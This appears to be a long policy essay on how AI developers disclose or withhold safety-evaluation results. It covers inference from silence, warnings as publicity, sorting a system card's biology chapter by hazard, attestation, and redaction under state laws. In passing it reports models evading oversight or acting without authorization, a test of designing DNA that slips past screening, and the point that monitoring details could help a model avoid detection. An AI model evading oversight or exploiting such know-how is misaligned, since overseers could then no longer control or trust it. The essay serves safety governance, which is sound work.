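Bostrom illustrates this problem with used cars. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a price that suits the average, and owners of good cars refuse to sell. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how sellers could avoid this outcome if they could prove the quality of their goods. Sellers of the best goods would disclose first, which would make those who stayed silent look worse.

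Suppose five developers know that their safeguards fail on 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15% of attempts. The average is 6%, so customers assume 6% for any developer that says nothing. The three developers below 6% gain by publishing. Customers then assume that the silent two average 11.5%, so the developer at 8% publishes as well. Only one developer is still silent, and customers can infer that its safeguards are the worst. Economists call this unraveling.

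Inferring bad results from a developer's silence depends on demanding assumptions. Publishing must have no downside, readers must be able to trust the figures, and everyone must know that each developer has a figure to publish. Customers must also notice who is silent and draw the right conclusion, which busy people may not do. Publishing dangerous findings may help someone do harm, a risk that a car seller doesn't face, so a responsible developer with good safeguards might stay silent too.

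Ronald Dye explained in 1985 how a company can withhold bad news when outsiders don't know whether it has any information. Imagine 100 developers, 40 of which never ran a certain test. Of the other 60, 48 got good results and published them, and 12 got bad results and said nothing. Readers see 52 silent developers and can't tell which of them ran the test, so the chance that a given one is hiding a bad result is 12 in 52, or about 23%.

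If each company published a dated list of every test it ran, those with bad results could no longer be mistaken for those that never ran the test. In the example, the 12 companies with bad results would stand out at once, and the 40 that skipped the test would have to explain why. General test names would barely help attackers. A company can also hide bad results by citing security, because outsiders can't tell whether the withheld material is really dangerous. An attestation that it is dangerous can remove some of that doubt.

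A fixed rule about what to withhold, such as GAO's practice of identifying all four chatbots by letter, prevents this leak. The probability that a model had crossed the threshold rose from 20% to 43% because developers withheld details three times as often for models that had crossed it. If developers withhold the same kind of detail for every model, the probability stays at 20%.

Exceptions weaken such a rule. Suppose a developer normally withholds the details but publishes them for a fifth of the models below the threshold, to reassure customers. Of 100 models, 84 now have missing details, and 20 of those crossed the threshold, so the probability that a model with missing details crossed it rises from 20% to 24%. That is a much smaller leak than before, but a rule that covers nearly everything also deprives readers of a lot of harmless information. A rule that covers only a narrow type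 of material and has no exceptions is better.

OpenAI's framework might reduce the guesswork about incidents because it names types of behaviour the company intends to report, such as evading oversight or acting without authorization. If these categories were clear and OpenAI reported every case in them, silence would mean it had found none. As long as the process is voluntary and internal, silence could also mean it had chosen not to disclose a case.

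### Warnings that work as advertising

Saying that a model is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. A business that reads about a model's ability to break into computers may want to use that model to test its own defences. Developers can therefore profit from warnings, and sceptics may dismiss accurate warnings as publicity.

OpenAI seems to have worried about this in July 2026, when it published a candid report on the problems that had forced it to take an internal model offline. That was apparently the pause after which it rebuilt its safeguards for long tasks. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the company did not share the report on its official account because it feared people would see it as self-promotional hype. Mowshowitz found it crazy that a company had to worry about that, but thought the concern plausible and the decision good. The decision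 made the report look less like an advertisement, but probably also meant fewer people saw the warning.

A developer's warning that its model is dangerous is weaker evidence of danger the more such warnings help sales. Suppose 30% of new models are unusually dangerous, and developers warn about 90% of those and 10% of the rest. A model that comes with a warning then has a 79% chance of being unusually dangerous. If the publicity tempts developers to warn about 60% of the rest instead of 10%, that chance falls to 39%.

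A warning is more convincing when the company gives something up. OpenAI's pause kept a new model from its own staff, which a company interested only in publicity would have little reason to do. But outsiders cannot easily observe an internal pause, so they have to trust the company's account unless an independent evaluator confirms it.

The groups suing in California have no doubt that the companies' warnings are sincere. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write. The companies could weaken the case by calling their warnings exaggerated, but that would give the public a reason to ignore the next one.

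An outside evaluator could warn the public that a current model has a dangerous ability without naming the model or the firm. The warning would then neither embarrass the firm nor advertise its product, since customers would not know which one to buy. Governments could get the name privately. This approach would suit only the short time while the developer repairs its safeguards, because it also shields the firm from pressure to improve.

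## Sorting a safety report line by line under current reporting rules

One paragraph of a system card can contain harmless facts, embarrassing ones and a few that might help an attacker. The biology chapter of the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 is a good chapter to sort because Anthropic defends two threshold decisions there at length. Three weeks later, Anthropic made the same decisions about Claude Opus 5.5 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1, so much of the reasoning is still in the earlier chapter.

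In the table, "likely uplift" means disclosure uplift, and the ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

| Item | Mode of transfer | Likely uplift | Cost to the firm | Recommended audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold decisions | Idea, but a broad one | Very low | Moderate, if customers or regulators take fright | Public |
| Scores on virology tests | Idea | Very low | Low to moderate | Public |
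| Number of test items | Usually none | None | Low, though a small number makes a result look weak | Public |
| Grading | None for rating scales, data for expert answers | None for scales, moderate or high for answers | Low | Scales public, answers private |
| Elicitation | Template | Very low for a general description, moderate for a procedure specific to weapons | Moderate, if the effort was poor or a rival could copy it | Description public, procedures for trusted specialists |
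| Threat models (CB-1 and CB-2) | Attention | Very low | Very low | Public |
| Test of evading DNA screening | Attention and idea | Low for the total, higher for the breakdown | Low | Total public, breakdown for specialists |
| The model's recurring mistakes | Attention | Low | Moderate | Public, in general terms |
| Red-team scenarios, which Anthropic left out | Data and template | Potentially high | Low | Private |

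### The hard rows

The screening test, designed by SecureBio, checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past DNA companies' checks and still assemble into a virus. To reach even Anthropic's lower level of concern, a model has to meet five criteria for all ten pathogens in the test. Mythos 5.1 met them for one pathogen, a result that is reassuring and reveals no method. But Anthropic also reported which criteria every model met and which ones the models struggled with. Like stage-by-stage figures in a threat model, these details show readers where a model needs outside help.

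The hazard is probably small here because Anthropic has little confidence in the automatic scoring, which can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not. Even so, the total alone would have supported the same conclusion. Anthropic could have sent the breakdown to the people who build screening software, to whom it would be most useful.

The model's mistakes are harder to classify. Red teamers found that Mythos 5.1 offered optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. It also made large scaling errors, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. An attacker who reads this learns not to trust the numbers. But acting on that warning takes expertise, and Anthropic observed that users who didn't know how to challenge the model tended to carry its errors forward. Legitimate scientists need the same warning. The mistakes are also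 a large part of the case for placing the model below CB-2, so withholding them would leave readers with an unsupported claim. Anthropic was right to publish the kinds of mistake the model makes, but a list of the wrong figures with their corrections would be a data hazard.

The difficult item in the elicitation row is a result from the crop-disease exercise. Two of the five teams had a specialist in plant disease, and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise together, agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

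The task was defensive, but an attacker could conclude from the result that a team without a specialist might manage an offensive one. Five teams are weak evidence for that. The result also bears directly on CB-2, which depends on whether a model can stand in for scarce specialists, and it counts against Anthropic's decision. Someone checking that decision needs this result more than almost anything else in the chapter, so it should be public.

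The red-team scenarios would be just as dangerous without Anthropic's name on them, so there is clearly a security reason to withhold them. But unless readers can see the scenarios, they can't judge whether the experts' ratings of them as largely feasible were fair.

### The Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biology evaluations sorts similar material into three tiers by audience. Eight of its 18 kinds of information can move between tiers depending on what the evaluation finds.

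| Tier | Audience | Usually stays in the tier | May move with the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, field, general methods, participants' backgrounds, methods and results for public benchmarks, limitations | Models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and known researchers | Detailed methods | Fully specified threat models, detailed interpretation, elicitation methods |
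| 3 | Those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Training data, private datasets | Specific weaknesses of a model |

Material can become more or less restricted. A main finding would normally be public, but the Forum would hold back one that confirmed a specific new biological threat. Details of a weakness in a model can reach a wider audience once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A description that identifies neither the model nor the method can go to trusted networks straight away.

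The advice on naming models is less consistent. The Forum favors naming a model that is already public, even at some risk, because outside security experts could then help. Elsewhere it advises against naming the tested model if the results show a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A developer that finds such a weakness in a released model could cite either passage.

When disclosure rules depend on test results, readers can also draw conclusions from an omission, such as a missing sample task. Developers can limit this problem by publishing the same minimum set of facts for every test and letting only the remaining details depend on the result.

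### Claims that a model cannot do something

Some of the experts behind the Forum's tiers want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the evidence mostly describes failed attempts, which give an attacker little to copy. Outsiders also need the details to catch a false claim, because one success can show that an ability exists, but failed attempts are convincing only if the testers tried hard enough.

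By this argument, Anthropic owed readers more detail about CB-2 than about CB-1. It treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities and applied the matching safeguards, so an error in that decision would mean unnecessary caution. An error in its claim that the model falls short of CB-2 could be dangerous. Outsiders have tried to check that claim. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that, as far as its authors know, the newest automated test for CB-2 dates from a system card published on May 28, three months earlier.

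The argument for openness depends on the developer's claim of inability, because the details are harmless only if that claim is correct. A model can also fail at a whole task while doing parts of it well. The red teamers found Mythos 5.1 very strong at choosing scenarios and planning logistics, and transcripts of those parts might help someone even though the complete plans had gaps. A later model may fill those gaps. Developers that claim inability should therefore say more about how hard they tried to get the model to succeed, which version they tested, how they graded it and where it failed, but they don't need to publish more of the test content.

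### Where misuse and business reasons mix

The Forum's brief gives both security and commercial reasons for secrecy, sometimes in the same sentence. It would keep training data private because of "misuse risks, proprietary concerns, and attention hazards". It also limits detailed methods to trusted networks when the methods are too sensitive or proprietary, and it groups private datasets with proprietary ones. The brief reflects the preliminary thinking of the Forum's members, who are AI developers, so it unsurprisingly includes their commercial interests.

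The commercial and safety reasons for withholding a test call for different treatment. A company may need to keep a harmless test from competitors because it was expensive to build, but a regulator can see it without risk to the public. Once the company stops using the test, it has less commercial reason to withhold it. A hazardous test may stay dangerous long after the company retires it, and even a regulator should handle it carefully. A label that combines the two reasons doesn't show who could safely see the material or when the company should reconsider withholding it.

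### What STREAM requires

The STREAM standard, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. The criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test is meant to help assess, the test's construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other comparison, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so an honest account of a bad test can earn full marks.

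Many of the criteria concern facts that could embarrass a developer but would not help an attacker. Developers should state how many times they ran a test, whether the graders agreed with each other, and what evidence would disprove their conclusion. They should also describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean and state how long staff had to interpret them before release. An answer of two days might alarm customers, but nobody can use it to make a weapon.

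STREAM gives credit only for information in the report itself, so that readers have all the evidence in one place. In the Mythos 5.1 chapter, Anthropic refers readers to earlier system cards for detailed descriptions of its older tests, and the section on the virology test doesn't state the number of questions. Anthropic has no security reason to omit the number, since SecureBio has published it for its original version of the test.

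Developers should also state which scores would count as strong evidence that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. Anthropic regards a virology score as notable if it reaches the experts' average. Mythos 5.1 scored more than two and a half times that average, and its two predecessors also passed easily, so the threshold can't rule out a dangerous ability in any of them.

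Anthropic disclosed more about a change to the same test. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the updated version, Opus 5 fell to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. This disclosure makes the test look less precise, but it doesn't help attackers, and it shows readers that they shouldn't read much into a gap of 0.03 or 0.04.

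STREAM also requires a sample question and answer for each test. Developers can black out the dangerous parts as long as readers can still see how hard the task is. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues hide the pathogen, the trait the model is asked to enhance and all the laboratory steps. They keep the answer's structure, the approximate length of each missing passage and a note that the question is of about average difficulty.

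### How attestation works

When a detail is too hazardous even for a redacted example, STREAM lets the developer omit it without losing credit. To qualify, the report must say that an independent party, such as a government AI institute, has seen the detail, and must include that party's attestation.

McCaslin and colleagues also excuse developers from publishing proprietary methods, so their standard too mixes the two kinds of reason for withholding material. This does less harm here because an outsider sees the withheld material whichever reason the developer gives.

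Outside evaluations are not automatically attestations. In the Opus 5.5 card, METR (2026) summarizes its tests of how much the model might speed up AI research. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. It wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR stated that it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds. The summary is useful evidence about the model's potential effect on AI research, but it can't be used to confirm anything that Anthropic withheld about biology.

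To be useful, an attestation about the Mythos 5.1 scenarios would have to be more specific than "We reviewed the material and found it appropriate to withhold." A reviewer could write, for example, that it had read all 12 scenarios, that nine contained steps an attacker could use, that its own ratings differed from the experts' by more than one point in two cases, and that nothing withheld contradicted the published conclusion. These numbers are invented, but a statement like this would give readers specific claims to evaluate. It would also show that Anthropic could have published the other three scenarios.

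The reviewer also needs to be able to disagree in public. SecureBio has published reports on its pre-release tests independently of the developers, and plans to continue when this is necessary for transparency. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar protection for evaluators who work inside a company with employee-like access. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control, so the company could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. They would also state whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

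The same paper shows how easily different reasons for withholding a finding can be confused. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fear embedded evaluators will uncover improprieties that have reputational and legal consequences. They suggest managing this risk partly through clear procedures for publishing findings and redacting sensitive information. Unless "sensitive" is strictly defined, a company could use those procedures to redact the improprieties.

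### A signed record of each restriction

Readers of an attestation learn that someone has checked the withheld material, but they may not know who decided to withhold it, why, or when anyone will review the decision. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a record that would include all three. The proposal has four levels of disclosure: public, public with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release.

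A committee would decide on each restriction. For research that a company uses to justify releasing a model, this would be a standing body with minutes, similar to the boards that review experiments on people. Its members would complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible the harm is and how large it would be.
3. Whether redaction, summary figures or controlled access would reduce the danger.
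4. Which level of disclosure the committee has chosen.
5. A date or condition for considering wider release.

If any part of the form is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. The form need not be public, but a short public log entry would give the level of disclosure, the review date, the general category of material and the names of those who signed. Anyone could challenge the restriction, the independence of the committee or a failure to review the decision on time. A second committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would then decide the challenge.

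For the Mythos 5.1 scenarios, the public entry might read "red-team scenarios, controlled access, review in September 2027", followed by the signatures. Attackers would learn nothing from it that the card doesn't already reveal, but outsiders would know whom to ask in a year.

The first part of the form makes it harder to pass off embarrassing information as dangerous. A company that wants to hide that it spent only three hours on elicitation has to name someone who could misuse that fact, which will be difficult. But Navaie intends the disclosure levels to protect commercial secrets too, and the form has no place for claims about those secrets. A company with a real trade secret would have to leave the threat model blank, which should lead to refusal, or make one up. A separate form could require the company to state which competitor would benefit, what the company would lose and why a regulator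 should not see the material.

Developers may not have time for this procedure. Anthropic published the Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 cards three weeks apart, and a committee could not debate every sentence of each. It could approve one rule for a whole category, such as all red-team scenarios, and meet again only for exceptions. Independent checking of any kind is still unusual in the field. In a pilot, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie coded this small sample alone, but the result suggests that such a committee would be a considerable change.

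### Redaction under California and New York law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of this a legal duty. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, they must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

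Embarrassment is not on the list, so a developer can't lawfully redact a failed test just because it looks bad. The developer might try to call the failure a trade secret, since trade secrets can include costly knowledge of what doesn't work. That claim could be fair for an unsuccessful training method, but it would be much harder to defend for the fact that a safeguard was off for eleven months.

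The statute lists trade secrets and public safety as separate grounds for redaction but attaches the same duties to both. A justification should normally identify the ground, but the law doesn't expressly require a label for each passage. A developer might therefore say only that it made its redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, which leaves readers unable to tell which redacted passages are dangerous. A regulator could reasonably ask the developer to mark each redaction "trade secret" or "public safety", since the label would hardly ever reveal what was removed.

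The clause also applies only to redactions in documents that the law requires. Developers have to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and a summary can omit a fact without showing that anything is missing. Anthropic never included the red-team scenarios in its system card, so their absence doesn't count as a redaction. The duty to describe redactions may therefore not cover the most important omissions. SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that prohibition might apply if an omission made the summary deceptive.

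Some developers go further in their own policies. Anthropic published a redacted version of its August 2026 risk report, which lists changes to the company's safety policy, including one on the scope and transparency of redactions.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, let a developer make "appropriate redactions" to its published safety protocol. The permitted grounds included trade secrets, the privacy of employees and customers, and public safety, as far as the developer could reasonably predict the risk. The developer did not have to explain each redaction to the public, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for the protocol. The developer could then withhold from them only what federal law required it to withhold.

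Under that design, a company could keep a trade secret from its competitors but not from the state. Officials could compare the two versions and see whether the company had hidden something merely embarrassing. New York's original clause would work well alongside California's, which gives the public more explanation but gives officials less clear access. New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, so the original clause now matters mainly as an alternative.

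An Illinois law, SB 315, may help with checking. Charnock and colleagues note that it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to examine whether they comply with its transparency rules. An auditor who could read the unredacted documents would be well placed to test whether the stated reasons for redactions were true. The audit would often come after the release it concerned, but a company that expected one would have less to gain from a false label.

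### When harmless items combine

One objection to sorting a report line by line is that a reviewer who approves each fact in isolation may miss facts that are harmless separately but useful to an attacker together. AI has made this problem worse, because chatbots can quickly assemble scattered public facts, as GAO's tests showed.

In the earlier invented example, the chances for search, details and execution were 50%, 50% and 2%, or 0.5% overall. If three disclosures each raise a different one of these chances by a fifth, to 60%, 60% and 2.4%, any one of them alone raises the total to 0.6%, a gain of 0.1 percentage points. Together they raise it to 0.864%, a gain of 0.364 points, whereas adding up the separate effects gives only 0.3. The line-by-line method therefore underestimates the danger here, but not by much. A fact that leaves all three chances unchanged, such as the number of questions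 in a test, adds nothing to the total.

Facts that are useless separately but complete each other are more dangerous. If one developer publishes a sample question with the pathogen blacked out, and another publishes the same question with only the technique removed, a reader can restore the whole question even though each developer redacted carefully. Unredacted samples can also add up. If five developers each published eight reports a year, each with a different question from the Virology Capabilities Test, they would release 40 of its 322 questions, about an eighth, in one year. The organisation that owns a test can prevent both problems by choosing one redacted sample for every developer to use.

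Different kinds of document can also combine, as when an attacker compares the biology scores in system cards with an independent ranking of safeguards.

After sorting the separate items, a reviewer should therefore read the whole report alongside the developer's earlier ones. If a combination of items is dangerous, removing one may be enough. The best choice is the item that attackers would find hardest to replace and readers need least.

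The objection has limits, because it could justify withholding almost anything. The nine items in the table make 36 pairs and 502 possible combinations of two or more, and an anxious or self-interested company could imagine an attacker using one of them. The company should have to identify the combination it fears on a confidential form like Navaie's, and explain what an attacker could do with the whole combination but not without the item it wants to remove.

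### Standards built on private judgement

The other objection is that even this much secrecy leaves outsiders dependent on other people's opinions. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards that way. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, is writing about the risk that people lose control of AI. She thinks companies' claims about that risk are too vague to verify or disprove, so hiring auditors to verify them would be premature. She argues that companies and outside investigators first need to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

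She gives three reasons for making the evidence public. Developers need enough detail to try each other's methods on their own systems, and public reports are the main way they learn about competitors' work. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, need the evidence to take part in the discussion. Published evidence also exposes weak evaluators, because nobody can tell from a verdict alone whether an evaluator did a good job or was too friendly to the company.

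This is a serious challenge to attestation, which replaces evidence with someone's word. It also casts doubt on the Forum's middle tier. Cotra says companies have tried to share evidence privately and found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons. If she is right, a finding that a developer reserves for "trusted networks" may reach almost nobody.

Reed and colleagues make the related point that, in biology, a wider group of reviewers could suggest better ways to run the tests, which a single trusted reviewer might never think of.

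Cotra's argument is easier to apply to loss of control than to biological weapons. An account of how a company monitors its own AI agents may reveal trade secrets, and might help a model avoid detection, but it rarely contains instructions for causing mass harm. In biology, some of the best evidence is working answers to dangerous questions. Cotra also accepts that evidence can't be fully public. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

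Cotra's objection leaves most of the table unchanged, because in seven of the nine rows the recommendation is to publish at least the information outsiders need most, and the grading scales in an eighth can be public too. The conflict is over the scenarios, the expert answers and some elicitation procedures. For these, her distinction between trusting an evaluator's honesty and trusting its judgement is useful. She accepts that outsiders will usually have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants outsiders to be able to reach their own conclusions on difficult scientific questions.

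An attestation can keep that distinction if it mainly reports facts. A reviewer can state how many scenarios it read, how many contained a complete sequence of steps, how often the model made an error that would have ruined the plan, and how many of those errors a non-specialist noticed. Outsiders would have to take the counts on trust, but they could still disagree with Anthropic about whether a model with that record can replace a scarce specialist, and propose a common rule for how many such errors should keep a model below CB-2.
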